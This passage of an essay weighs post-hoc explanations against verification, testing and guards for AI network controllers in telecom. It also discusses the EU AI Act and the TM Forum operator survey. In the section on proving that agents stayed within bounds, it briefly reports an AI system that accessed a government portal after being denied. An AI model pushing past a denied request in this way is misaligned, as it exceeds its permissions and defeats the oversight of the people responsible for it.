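Checking a service guarantee would mean comparing the measured delay with 10 ms, or proving that the delay cannot exceed 10 ms. The researchers say their method checks consistency and gives no formal guarantee, and they suggest combining it with formal verification.

### Certifying behaviour instead of explaining it

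Afroogh and colleagues want to replace post-hoc explanation with certification as the basis for relying on AI. Experts in the field would test a system's outputs against established knowledge and real outcomes, using protocols agreed by the scientific community. Nobody would have to claim to understand the system's internal workings. Similarly, doctors can reasonably prescribe a drug whose mechanism nobody fully knows if good trials show that it works and how often it does harm.

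Verification in this sense is broader than what a solver does, and mostly means careful testing. It addresses premise 5 more directly than explanation does because it examines the system's behavior. But networks differ from patients in ways that make certification harder.

A drug keeps its composition after the trial and human bodies change slowly, but an operator may retrain a model every month, while customers buy new phones and suppliers change their software. A certificate based on tests covers only the tested version of the model under the test conditions, so somebody has to keep renewing it. Afroogh and colleagues call for continuing expert oversight. A solver's proof covers every state that meets its assumptions, including traffic that has never occurred before, so it can remain valid when traffic changes. But retraining the model changes its weights and requires a new proof, which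 would take another 4.5 hours for the Aurora requirement that took longer to prove.

Certification also needs a formal requirement that matches what people want, and the two can easily differ. In the proof that Aurora slows down in "poor" conditions, the formula defines poor conditions as a delay close to its minimum while the computer sends at least twice as much as arrives. This describes a link with little buffer space, which drops packets immediately. The proof doesn't cover links with large buffers, where packets queue and delay climbs. For Pensieve, the requirement in words is to lower the quality, but the formula only rules out choosing the highest one. *Reinfier and Reintrainer* (2024), which presents a competing tool, attributes an error in a whiRL result for Aurora to a wrongly encoded requirement.

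Each added application also increases the number of combinations that might conflict. Ten xApps form 45 pairs and 1,013 combinations of two or more. Soundrarajan and colleagues consider verifying models in isolation insufficient and call for guarantees about the whole system, which none of the proofs above provides.

Explanations, like proofs and tests, go out of date when the model changes and usually cover one application at a time. A limited proof or a well-designed test gives better evidence that a controller is safe to deploy than an explanation does. Proofs and tests are less useful after a failure, when an engineer has to find the fault or tell a customer why a connection dropped.

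### Where requirements come from

Defenders of XAI can reply that somebody has to write the requirements, and that explanations help people decide what to require. For example, once the trees had revealed that the intrusion detectors relied on the TTL value, an engineer could require that a detector's classification stay the same when only the TTL changes. A tester can check this on millions of flows, and a solver might prove it for a small model. Soundrarajan and colleagues also suggest using explanations to identify the limits of a model's operation, so that a solver has fewer states to search.

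Verification can also help explain a controller. Amir and colleagues learned from the solver's results, without any attribution method, when each copy of Aurora would fail to slow down. These results are explanations of a kind, and they hold for every state in the range the solver examined.

Explaining a controller's model can reveal requirements that nobody would have thought of otherwise. Many other requirements can be set without an explanation. For example, a customer's contract sets the limit on delay, and a regulator sets the limit on transmission power. Explanations can also suggest requirements only for behaviour that appeared in the cases someone explained. If no recorded state includes two failed neighbouring cells, the explanations will not prompt anyone to specify what the controller must do in that situation.

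## When explanations take the place of reliable design

The five premises are meant to show that an operator may deploy a system based on its explanations. The argument depends mostly on premise 5, that the explained and supervised system stays safe in conditions not yet seen. To find out whether this is true of a particular controller, the operator has to use proofs, tests and limits on what the controller can do. If these show that the controller is safe, they justify deploying it with or without explanations, and if they don't, explanations can't make up for that.

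A small decision tree that controls the network directly is a partial exception, but even then the reason to deploy it is that someone has checked every leaf against a requirement.

The evidence for the premises also comes from different systems. Explanations helped researchers find shortcuts in attack detectors, helped factory workers catch wrong outputs, and took milliseconds to generate on a powerful graphics processor. An operator would need explanations that do all three for the same controller.

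### Three ways to lose a safeguard

In practice, an operator may accept an explanation, or something presented as one, in place of a safeguard it would otherwise have demanded.

Buyers can accept an explanation in place of test results. For example, a supplier might show a chart in which sensible KPIs have the highest SHAP scores, and the buyer might never ask how the xApp performed in a second network. There is some evidence of this for single outputs, as security analysts have said they would accept less accurate ones if the explanation seemed relevant. For whole systems, the claim rests on argument. In *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Chung, Chung and colleagues (2024) predict that companies will put substantial resources into explainable models to reduce their legal risk, even if accuracy and safety do not improve. They infer this from laws and market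 conditions rather than measuring it.

Instead of blocking dangerous changes in software, an operator can have an engineer read the agent's explanation and approve each change. In experiments, reviewers given heatmaps still accepted some of the AI's wrong outputs, about 3% of them in a factory and about half in radiology. A software limit that requires at least 10 blocks of radio capacity rejects every smaller allocation, but it enforces only that rule. A reviewer may notice a danger that nobody wrote a rule for, so an operator has reason to want both. The experiments don't show whether operators actually replace limits with reviewers, though the worry is plausible.

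A policy or an explanation report can replace the work it describes when a company produces it because a rule requires one, and nobody uses it to check or change the system. The closest evidence of this is a survey of operators.

### TM Forum's survey of 130 operators

In June, the industry association TM Forum (2026) announced that 72% of operators believe their AI is trustworthy but only 14% can produce evidence of this. TM Forum and IBM's Institute for Business Value surveyed 130 people in charge of AI decisions at 130 operators worldwide. According to the press release, TM Forum conducted the survey in partnership with IBM, but *AI trust and AI assurance*, TM Forum's page for a webinar on the results, credits IBM's institute with carrying it out.

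The percentages correspond to about 94 and 18 operators, so only about one in five of the confident operators could show an outsider that its AI was trustworthy. In *Why trust and assurance are key to AI success*, Newman, TM Forum's chief analyst, describes the proof as "externally reviewable evidence". An operator with thorough internal tests that no outsider may see would presumably not qualify. Newman adds that operators based their confidence on having developed a governance programme, meaning rules for AI and ways to monitor compliance. This fits the worry about documents, because having rules seems to have reassured people who could not show that their systems followed them.

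The survey does not show that the other operators' AI is untrustworthy. It also doesn't show that explanations replaced tests, since Newman lists explainability, traceability and assurance among the things operators still need to put in place. The answers concern operators' AI in general and may not hold for radio control. They are self-reported by people with a stake in the results, and TM Forum has a stake too, because it launched a certification scheme for trustworthy AI four months later.

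Newman reports that operators' deployment and governance of AI moved roughly in step, although the researchers had expected operators to deploy AI faster than they could govern it. He also quotes an unnamed chief AI officer who had never seen boards so willing to take risks for the sake of a press release about AI, but this is one person's impression and the survey data do not support it.

### Proving that an agent stayed within its bounds

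By autumn, operators were discussing proof more urgently, after several incidents in which AI agents took unexpected actions. TelecomTV's *Autonomous networks are one thing* mentions an AI system that accessed an Australian government portal after the portal denied its first request. John Saw, chief technology officer of T-Mobile US, said his company was investing more in monitoring and reacting to AI. His counterpart at AT&T, Jeremy Legg, warned that agents and outside software suppliers could create security risks that no operator can solve alone.

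Terje Jensen, a security officer at the Norwegian operator Telenor, thinks operators should keep adapting their plans without putting them on hold. Telenor has tested the most capable AI models on its own software, and they found vulnerabilities, not all of them critical. It also wants suppliers to report vulnerabilities before a patch is ready, and it is reviewing its recovery plans. These tests and preparations don't depend on an agent explaining itself.

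Guy Lupo, who leads TM Forum's work on trustworthy AI, told TelecomTV that a network can reach Level 4 autonomy and still not be trusted. He thinks an operator should be able to say where a model came from, what data it was trained on and what instructions it received. The operator should also know which agent took an action, what changed, whether the agent had permission and why it made the decision. He warned that logs may not be enough, because operators need to reconstruct decisions as well as know that an event occurred.

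Lupo's questions call for different kinds of evidence. Supplier records can cover those about origin and training. A log written by the platform can show who acted and what changed, and a program can compare the action with the agent's permissions. The hardest question is why the agent acted, because its own rationale may omit what influenced it. Rerunning the decision with altered inputs can help, but it is slow, so it suits investigations better than routine supervision.

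A permission check is also more useful before an action than after it. At a TM Forum event in Dallas in October, more than 200 developers in 40 teams built controls for a simulated autonomous telecom operation. The winning team, from Infosys, built controls that stopped operations that breached set limits and passed only those to a human to decide. This is easier in a simulation than in a live network, though, because somebody has to know in advance what to limit.

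TM Forum's certification, announced the same month with Accenture and ten founding operators, assigns trust levels to AI systems. It covers policy, people, process and platform controls, and operators have to produce evidence of how well the controls work. The certification's value will depend largely on the kind of evidence required, because training records and written policies are easy to collect but would not show that an agent could exceed its permissions.

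### What the EU AI Act requires

Most of the duties in the European Union's 2024 AI Act concern systems it classes as high-risk. The Act distinguishes the provider, who develops a system or has it developed, from the deployer, who uses it. For an xApp, these would typically be the software supplier and the network operator.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity to which the provider tested the system, and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect them. They must also describe, but only "where applicable", the system's ability to supply information for explaining its output. A provider therefore cannot meet the article by offering an explanation instead of test results.

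Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee the system while it is in use. They must be able to interpret and override its output, and to stop the system in a safe state. They must also remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on the system, which the Act calls automation bias. A recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya adds that, where appropriate, the system should have built-in constraints it cannot override. The legislators thus expected reviewers and technical limits to work together, although recitals are not binding. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, a high-risk system remains high-risk under the Commission's draft guidelines even if a human reviewer is added.

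Article 15 requires a system to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently throughout its lifecycle, but it gives no figures. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in the provisions on robustness and cybersecurity.

Technical standards are supposed to supply the detail, and a provider that follows an official one is presumed to comply. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, only one standard for high-risk systems had appeared by then, and the others were still in development. The published standard covers quality management in organisations that provide AI.

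### Which network systems the Act covers

Most of the models described so far probably fall outside these duties. Network systems can be high-risk if they are safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, but the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret this category narrowly. According to the summary in McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, the system must directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity, and the authorities must have designated the operator a "critical entity" under a separate directive. Systems used only for cybersecurity don't count, which would exclude intrusion detectors.

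*Critical Infrastructure*, the Commission's set of draft examples, excludes network optimization, load prediction and the handling of trouble tickets from the category, but includes a fire-alarm controller in a cloud computing centre.

In July 2026, the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amended Act no longer treats a system as a safety component if it is used only for non-safety aspects of tasks such as performance optimization or automation. But a system whose failure would endanger health and safety still qualifies, whatever else it is used for.

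A controller that divides capacity among ordinary broadband customers should therefore fall outside the category. One that could leave an ambulance service without capacity is harder to classify. Its supplier may call it an optimizer, which the draft examples exclude in general terms, but those examples predate the Omnibus by seven weeks. An operator with such a controller would need legal advice and would be unwise to treat the draft as settled.

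Article 86 gives people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them, but it expressly excludes critical infrastructure. A customer therefore cannot use it to demand an explanation of a network controller's decisions, even if the controller is classed as high-risk under that heading. Data protection law may still help when software makes a decision about a person, such as disconnecting a customer suspected of fraud. AlgoSoc notes that Article 86 applies only where data protection law does not already provide a right to an explanation.

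The Omnibus also postponed the duties. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026, for the category that includes critical infrastructure, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices. The new exclusion for optimizers may not apply until August 2028, according to Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks digital regulation. A high-risk system in use before its start date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, so operators that retrain a controller every month will want to know whether retraining counts as a significant change.

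### Whether explanation duties become box-ticking

Chung and colleagues fear that requiring explanations will create a false sense of security in AI governance. Laws call for transparency without setting a technical threshold, "explainability" has several meanings, and every explanation method fails in some circumstances. Companies that want to limit their legal risk will therefore buy or build whatever passes for an explanation. A legal threshold then replaces the scientific standard, and the regulator, the company and the public all believe that somebody understands the system.

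Part of this argument is out of date because Chung and colleagues worked from a draft of the AI Act and a proposed liability directive that the Commission withdrew in 2025. They saw explainability becoming a requirement in practice for all AI in the EU. The final Act lists information for explaining outputs as only one item among several that concern measured performance, and most network systems seem to be exempt anyway.

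Some evidence supports the other side. Rakhee Chachra of IBM's institute told Newman that regulation appeared to act as a "readiness accelerator", since it was associated in the survey with a stronger approach to AI risk. This association does not show that regulation caused the difference. Operators in strictly regulated countries may already have been better organized, or may only have more documentation to show.

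Contracts could still reduce explainability in networks to a box-ticking exercise. McCann FitzGerald notes that critical entities may demand compliance with the high-risk rules in their procurement documents, and other operators could do the same. If a tender requires only that the xApp be explainable, any supplier can meet that requirement with a SHAP chart.

A more precise demand for an explanation is harder to satisfy with paperwork. Chung and colleagues describe a US law that requires lenders who refuse credit to give the specific principal reasons, not just cite a score or an internal standard. They consider this rule workable because it covers such a narrow activity. An operator could be just as specific by asking the supplier to halve the reported load in 1,000 recorded cases, rerun the xApp and report how the allocations change. The supplier would have to run the model to answer,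 and the operator could repeat the check.

### What test results cannot answer

Defenders of explanation duties can say that test results don't give people who have been harmed the information they need. To appeal against a decision or claim compensation, people need to know what happened in their own case. Suppose a hospital's network slice fails for ten minutes one evening. The operator can show that the controller met its targets in 99.99% of test intervals, but the hospital can't tell from this what happened in those ten minutes.

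Engineers reviewing an incident have the same need. If the log shows that the controller cut the slice to 6 blocks, an engineer can rerun the stored decision with one reading changed. The rerun might show that the controller would have allocated 14 blocks if a faulty counter had not reported an empty buffer. That information, which no table of test results would contain, helps the operator decide whether to repair the counter or return the controller to its supplier, and which of the two suppliers should pay.

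The defence is sound, but accountability does not always require explanation. If the contract promises the hospital 20 Mbit/s, the operator owes compensation whenever it delivers less, whatever the model was doing. Such a rule may protect customers better than a right to an explanation, because they don't have to understand or dispute the model's reasons. Explanation matters more when the decision itself is in dispute, as when an operator disconnects someone for suspected fraud.

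Both uses also come after the event, so they do not help an operator judge beforehand whether the controller will fail. They are still good reasons to store the data an explanation will need, and to refuse an xApp whose supplier won't allow reruns.

### A slice controller before it goes live

Suppose an operator wants to buy an xApp that divides a cell's 50 blocks of capacity among three slices every 250 ms. One slice serves the emergency services and needs 4 Mbit/s. The supplier provides a report showing that the amount of data in this slice's buffer has the greatest influence on its share, and that the share grows as the buffer fills. The operator's engineers find this sensible, and the report happens to be faithful.

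Existing guidance on the AI Act can help with a checklist even if the Act does not apply. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15* calls for documented accuracy, error rates and limits, and for completed robustness tests under difficult conditions. appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information* links explanation techniques to the parts of Article 13 about interpreting and explaining outputs. Neither covers everything needed to operate a network slice.

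| What the operator needs to know | Evidence | Can an explanation supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| What service each slice must receive | Contracts, licence conditions, engineers' knowledge | In part: it may suggest a requirement that nobody had considered |
| Whether the xApp beats the present controller | A trial of both in the same cells under the same traffic | No |
| How it behaves in unfamiliar conditions | Tests in a second network, with simulated failures and crowds | No |
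| Whether it relies on a shortcut | A surrogate tree or attribution scores, followed by tests with altered inputs | In part: it can show where to look |
| Whether the emergency slice keeps its minimum service | A verified guard that checks every action | No |
| Whether it conflicts with other applications | Joint tests with the xApps already installed | In part: it can help trace a conflict that the tests reveal |
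| Whether the fallback takes over in time | Timed drills | No |
| Whether staff notice when it goes wrong | A trial that includes deliberate errors | No: the trial has to test the explanations as well |
| Whether engineers can reconstruct a decision | The platform's record of inputs, model version, and proposed and executed actions | No: later explanations depend on this record |
| Why one decision turned out as it did | Reruns of the stored decision with altered inputs | Yes |
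| Whether a retrained version is still safe | The same tests again | No |

The operator then simulates the failure of a neighbouring cell. Hundreds of extra phones crowd into this cell, and the emergency crews' devices struggle to connect. Devices that have not connected have little data queued, so the slice's buffer stays nearly empty. The xApp treats this as low demand and cuts the slice to 6 blocks, which makes connecting even harder.

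The supplier's report was correct about the buffer, but the engineers still missed the danger because an empty buffer in the recorded traffic had always meant that the crews needed little capacity. An explanation becomes useful once the test has exposed the failure. An engineer reruns the decisions with a fuller buffer, sees the share rise to 14 blocks and concludes that the xApp needs another input, such as the number of failed connection attempts. Only the supplier can add this input and retrain the model.

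In the meantime, the operator can install a guard. A fixed minimum of 10 blocks can fall short in poor radio conditions, so the guard divides 4 Mbit/s by the current rate per block to find how many blocks to reserve. It reserves 8 blocks when each carries 0.5 Mbit/s and 16 when each carries 0.25. Below 0.08 Mbit/s per block, even all 50 blocks cannot carry 4 Mbit/s, so the guard has to alert the staff and move the crews to another cell or frequency band if one is available.

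On current evidence, the operator should not deploy the xApp across the whole network. The operator could reasonably start with a few cells that don't carry emergency traffic, with the guard and fallback running and the old controller ready to take over again. The xApp can be extended to the emergency slice once the retrained version has passed the outage test.

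## Research that could reduce the limits

The supplier's report on the slice controller was accurate, but the engineers found the danger only when they simulated an outage. Researchers are trying to make explanations more useful by attaching proofs to them, testing them against known answers, writing them in terms engineers use, and designing them for a particular action. Each approach would strengthen one or two of the premises.

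### Formal explanations

A formal explanation comes with a proof, so it would strengthen premise 1. Like the sufficient sets in the alarm example, it lists inputs whose current values guarantee the model's output. Researchers call a list with no unnecessary inputs a sufficient reason or an abductive explanation.

Suppose a controller admits traffic to a slice under the rule

$$\text{admit}=E\ \text{or}\ (C\ \text{and}\ Q),$$

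where *E* means that the traffic comes from the emergency services, *C* that the slice has free capacity, and *Q* that the sender is within its quota. A request arrives for which all three are true, and the controller admits it. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) describes a procedure for finding a sufficient reason. It starts with all the inputs, frees one at a time, and puts an input back if the output could then change.

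| Input freed | Inputs still fixed | Could the controller refuse? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *E* | *C*, *Q* | No | Leave *E* out |
| *C* | *Q* | Yes, if the traffic is not for an emergency and the slice is full | Keep *C* |
| *Q* | *C* | Yes, if the traffic is not for an emergency and the sender is over quota | Keep *Q* |

The sufficient reason is therefore *C* and *Q*. If the procedure instead frees *C* first and then *Q*, the sufficient reason is *E* alone. Both reasons are true, but an engineer who sees only the first might wrongly conclude that the controller would have refused the request if the slice had been full. In that case, the controller would still have admitted the request as emergency traffic.

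A person can check this rule by hand, but a neural network needs a solver's proof for each row of the table, like the proofs used to verify controllers. A model with 20 KPIs therefore needs 20 proofs. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) notes that these problems are NP-complete, so with known methods the solving time can grow exponentially with the size of the model. In *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models* (2026), one type of solver took hours to find explanations, even though the neurons in these networks only fire or stay silent.

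Researchers can save time by accepting longer lists. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* replaces the neural network with a smaller one, built so that any list sufficient for the small network is also sufficient for the original. The list may contain unnecessary inputs, so the method gradually enlarges the small network to shorten it. *FAME* (2026) works with ranges of possible outputs, much as bound propagation does. It reports the first explanations of this kind for a ResNet, a deep image-recognition model, on a standard set of small photographs where exact methods become impractical.

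Some problems would remain even with faster solvers. The guarantee has to hold for every combination of inputs, including those that never occur in the network, so the list may include a KPI only to rule out an impossible state. If the list contains a load of 87.3%, the guarantee covers only cases with exactly that load. A proven reason can also be a poor basis for the decision. A solver might prove that the empty buffer alone made the slice controller cut the emergency share to 6 blocks, but the proof would not show that the crews were unable to connect.

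### Tests with known answers

Most explanations come without a proof that they are correct, but researchers can test explanation methods on models whose workings they already know. To test premise 1, they build a model that depends on inputs they chose. For example, they could write a slice controller that uses buffer size and channel quality but ignores load, and run it in a simulated network where load and buffer size rise together. If a method lists load among the controller's inputs, the explanation is wrong, even if it looks sensible.

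Researchers can test the first half of premise 2 by planting a fault. They could train 20 attack detectors on traffic in which the TTL value reveals the attacks, and 20 on traffic without this shortcut. They would then change the TTL values to confirm that the first 20 detectors depend on them, because a model may not use a planted shortcut. Analysts would see an explanation of each detector and decide whether that detector has the fault.

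Suppose analysts use explanations to look for a shortcut in 40 detectors, and they flag 16 of the 20 that have it and 6 of the 20 that don't. If 10 of 100 detectors on the market had the shortcut, analysts with the same error rates would flag 8 of those 10 and 27 of the other 90. Only 23% of the flagged detectors would have the shortcut, compared with 2 of the 65 they cleared, or 3%. The explanations would therefore be useful for choosing which detectors to test first, but a poor basis for rejecting one.

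Benchmarks with known answers, including *CTBench* and *FaulT-Bench*, already exist for AI agents that diagnose network faults, but premise 1 requires tests that check explanations of a model. The work on suppressor variables included such tests on artificial data.

Research on 5G and 6G could benefit from such tests, because much of its validation is weak. Of the 72 studies that Kabeer and colleagues reviewed, only six reported testing a method on a separate site, dataset or platform. Four reported holding back test data from a different time or place, and four measured a network KPI after carrying out an action. These counts are minimums, since the reviewers counted only what each study reported explicitly. Thirteen studies used the same phone records, which Telecom Italia collected in 2013 and 2014.

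XMLAD, an anomaly detector in the review, reportedly found 100% of the anomalies. But those anomalies came from a proxy list based on KPIs and outliers, and nobody had independently confirmed that they were real faults. Testing the detector on deliberately planted faults would have let the researchers compare its results with faults they knew were real.

A method that finds injected faults in a simulation may fail in a live network, a weakness that Kabeer and colleagues call a transfer gap. Researchers can also inject as many faults as they like, but only ones they can think of. Simulations can therefore show that a method fails, but a method that finds every planted fault might still miss a shortcut the researchers didn't anticipate.

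### Explanations in operators' own concepts

Engineers think about congestion and fading signals, and seldom about details such as the size of a buffer three readings ago. Explanations in engineers' terms would mainly strengthen premise 4, because people can question a claim only if they understand it. Xiao and colleagues want explanations of radio models to refer to things such as channel statistics and beam states, and want researchers to judge explanations by how useful they are for diagnosis as well as how readable they are.

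Patel, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Agua*, present a tool that explains learned network controllers in this way. It works as follows:

1. A language model reads a survey paper on the field and proposes concepts, such as "Volatile Network Conditions" or "Rapidly Depleting Buffer". An operator edits the list, and software removes near-duplicates.
2. A language model describes each recorded input in words by filling in a form. Software then rates the similarity between this description and each concept as low, medium or high.
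3. A small neural network learns to predict the ratings from the controller's internal activations.
4. A linear formula learns to reproduce the controller's output from the predicted ratings. Its weights show how much each concept contributes.

The language model helps only to build the explainer, so it takes no time during operation.

In one example, a video controller called Gelato chose a low picture quality although the buffer was recovering. Trustee's pruned tree had 61 nodes, and the path to this decision went through seven of them. Agua's explanation listed "Extreme Network Degradation" as the main reason, with a small contribution from a recent improvement. Patel and colleagues checked this against the data and found that the time needed to deliver two seconds of video had risen from one second to three, then fallen to two.

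They also measured fidelity on unseen data, and compared Agua with Trustee.

| Controller | Concepts | Trustee, pruned tree | Agua |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gelato (video quality) | 16 | 0.949 | 0.983 |
| Aurora (congestion control) | 8 | 0.235 | 0.936 |
| LUCID (attack detection) | 10 | 0.977 | 1.000 |

Agua has a large advantage only on Aurora. It also uses more information, because it reads the controller's internal activations, while Trustee needs only inputs and outputs. An operator whose supplier keeps the xApp's internals secret could use Trustee but not Agua.

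High fidelity does not show that the concepts describe the controller correctly. If someone swapped the names "Increasing Packet Loss" and "Low Network Utilization" in the finished explainer for Aurora, the formula would still give the same outputs and fidelity would stay at 0.936, but every explanation that mentions either concept would be false.

A missing concept can mislead engineers too. Aurora's list has no entry for a handover between cells. If a controller had learned to slow down during handovers, Agua would have to explain this using the concepts on the list, perhaps packet loss. Engineers would recognise the term and might look for congestion that does not exist.

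In *Measuring Concept Completeness for Explainability in AI-Driven Network Functions*, Niedermayer, Monschein and Waldhorst tried to measure how much Agua's concepts leave out. They treated the model's internal activations for each input as a point in a 3,096-dimensional space, and each concept as a direction in that space. Completeness is the share of the points' variance that lies within the subspace the concepts span. It was 13% for video and attack detection, and 9% for congestion control.

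The researchers consider low scores normal in a space with so many dimensions and propose a second measure that ignores the minor directions. On this measure, congestion control scores about 76%, which they call substantial completeness, and the other two score between 58% and 64%, which they call moderate completeness.

The second measure is far too generous. Imagine a space with only two dimensions, where 90% of the variance is horizontal and 10% vertical, and a single concept that points 80 degrees away from the horizontal. The share of variance along this concept is

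$$0.9\cos^2 80^\circ+0.1\sin^2 80^\circ\approx 0.12.$$

The second measure drops the vertical direction and projects the concept onto the horizontal one. The projected concept fully covers that direction, so the score is 90%. Any concept that is not exactly vertical would get the same score. Similarly, almost any eight directions, even random ones, would fully cover the eight main directions of a larger space once projected onto them.

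Niedermayer and colleagues tested their measures on artificial data with known answers, but they supplied only correct concepts. Adding random concepts for comparison would have revealed the problem. The first measure is more informative, but a low score does not prove that an explanation is wrong, because the uncovered variance may have little effect on the controller's decisions.

A more direct test would simulate traffic in which only packet loss increases. If the value of the packet-loss concept rises and the controller changes its rate as the formula predicts, the concept's label is justified, at least for that kind of traffic.

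### Explanations tied to an action

In *Agua*'s example, the engineer learns why the controller chose a low quality, but still has to decide what to do about it. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should have settled what explanations are for before inventing methods. They had a language model answer questions about 617 papers from three leading machine-learning conferences. According to its answers, 77% of the papers proposed a new method, but only 11% formally defined what an explanation should achieve and 11% included a user study. The team checked 25 of the answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them.

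Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 people who had used explanation methods. About three-quarters said the methods had helped moderately or significantly, but 44% did not know how to check an explanation's quality, and 24% had either not evaluated faithfulness or assumed it. The researchers caution that people with good experiences may have been more willing to respond.

Under one proposal, designers of an explanation meant to support a decision or a repair would specify what can change as a result, who may change it and how the change reaches the system. This would strengthen the second half of premise 2, about remedies. For example, a security analyst using an attack detector that relies on TTL can overrule an alert but can't retrain the detector, so they need a warning that TTL is unreliable in their network. The supplier can collect new training traffic, so it needs the misclassified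 flows and the rule they exposed.

*Trustworthy, Explainable, and Sustainable Decentralized Intelligence for 6G Networks* suggests that network nodes training a model together could automatically give less weight to a neighbour's update if its explanations do not fit their local evidence. This clearly defines how a node should act on an explanation, but an unfaithful explanation could make it discount a good update.

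An explanation can correctly identify part of how a model works and still be a poor tool for changing the model. Moshkovitz and colleagues cite studies in which explanations based on a language model's internal features were worse at steering its behaviour than simpler methods. Whether explanations help network engineers act better is a separate question that researchers need to test in a trial.

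### A field trial in an operations centre

The trial would take place during ordinary shifts in a network operations centre, where a model diagnoses faults and recommends repairs. The operator would randomly assign engineers to three groups, which would all receive the same recommendations.

| Group | What engineers see |
|---|---|
| No explanation | The recommendation alone |
| Explanation | The recommendation and an explanation of the model's output |
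| Test evidence | The recommendation and the model's record on similar faults, for example "right in 61 of 100 tests with a neighbouring cell down" |

The third group, which receives test evidence, is important because explanations may beat the bare recommendation only because any extra information helps engineers. Comparing explanations with test evidence shows whether an operator should pay for explanations or for more testing.

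The operator mixes injected cases into the normal queue. It should cause the model's errors by feeding the model a faulty counter or by using a version trained on a shortcut. Overwriting a correct recommendation with a wrong one would spoil the trial, because the explanation would still describe the original output. Software sends any repair ordered in an injected case to a simulated copy of the network, so customers are not harmed. In a second phase, the cases come from conditions absent from the training data, such as a failed neighbouring cell or a new type of device.

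The main outcomes are the share of wrong recommendations that engineers catch and the share of correct ones they overrule. Repair time runs from the ticket until service recovers, including time lost on a wrong first repair. Service loss is the gap between promised and delivered throughput, added up over time. A slice promised 20 Mbit/s that gets 12 for ten minutes loses 8 × 600 = 4,800 Mbit.

With three groups to compare, the earlier estimate of 90 wrong outputs per group, for telling a catch rate of 50% from one of 30%, rises to about 120. But ten answers from one engineer tell less than single answers from ten engineers. The standard correction multiplies the number by

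$$1+(m-1)\rho,$$

where *m* is the number of wrong recommendations each engineer judges and *ρ* measures how similar one person's answers are. With *m* = 10 and *ρ* = 0.1, the factor is 1.9. Each group then needs about 229 wrong recommendations, or 23 engineers, which makes 69 in all. If one recommendation in ten is wrong, each engineer judges 100 in the first phase. If the error rate rises to 30% in the second phase, 33 or so more are enough.

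A large operator could run this trial alone, and smaller ones could share one. They should decide in advance what each result would mean. If the explanation group catches more errors than the other two groups in both phases, without overruling many more correct recommendations, premise 4 has good support for that model and those engineers. If the group does well at first but worse than the others in unfamiliar conditions, the operator should remove the explanations from routine decisions. The trial could not settle premise 5, because it covers only the conditions someone chose to simulate.

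### Reforming explainable AI or moving the effort elsewhere

Moshkovitz and colleagues want researchers to give priority to definitions, testable claims and evaluation with users, though they do not ask for a pause in developing new methods. Martens and colleagues similarly want to shift attention from how to generate explanations to when explanations are appropriate and beneficial. They think researchers' own interests have driven much of the field.

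Afroogh and colleagues would instead put the research effort into certification, and Cynthia Rudin would put it into interpretable models. But Rudin also co-authored *Position*, which argues for post-hoc methods because nobody knows how to build interpretable versions of many modern models, including large language models. The paper also favors interpretable models where they are feasible.

Reformers have to explain why more research should succeed when so much has achieved little. Moshkovitz and colleagues reject one possible answer, a comparison with deep learning, which also began with methods that worked before anyone had a theory of them. Benchmark accuracy showed which deep learning methods were improving, but research on explanations has no signal that clear. Tests with planted dependencies could provide one, at least for faithfulness, and they cost far less than a field trial.

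Whether to fund better explanations or better safeguards and tests depends on the type of network decision. In control loops that run too fast for people, funding a guard or a joint test of two xApps improves safety more than funding a better explanation. Better explanations are worth pursuing for fault-finding and incident reviews. The choice is harder for recommendations that an engineer has a few minutes to review, because the engineer must divide that time between the explanation and the test evidence. Neither supporters of explanation nor supporters of testing have yet shown which helps network engineers more.
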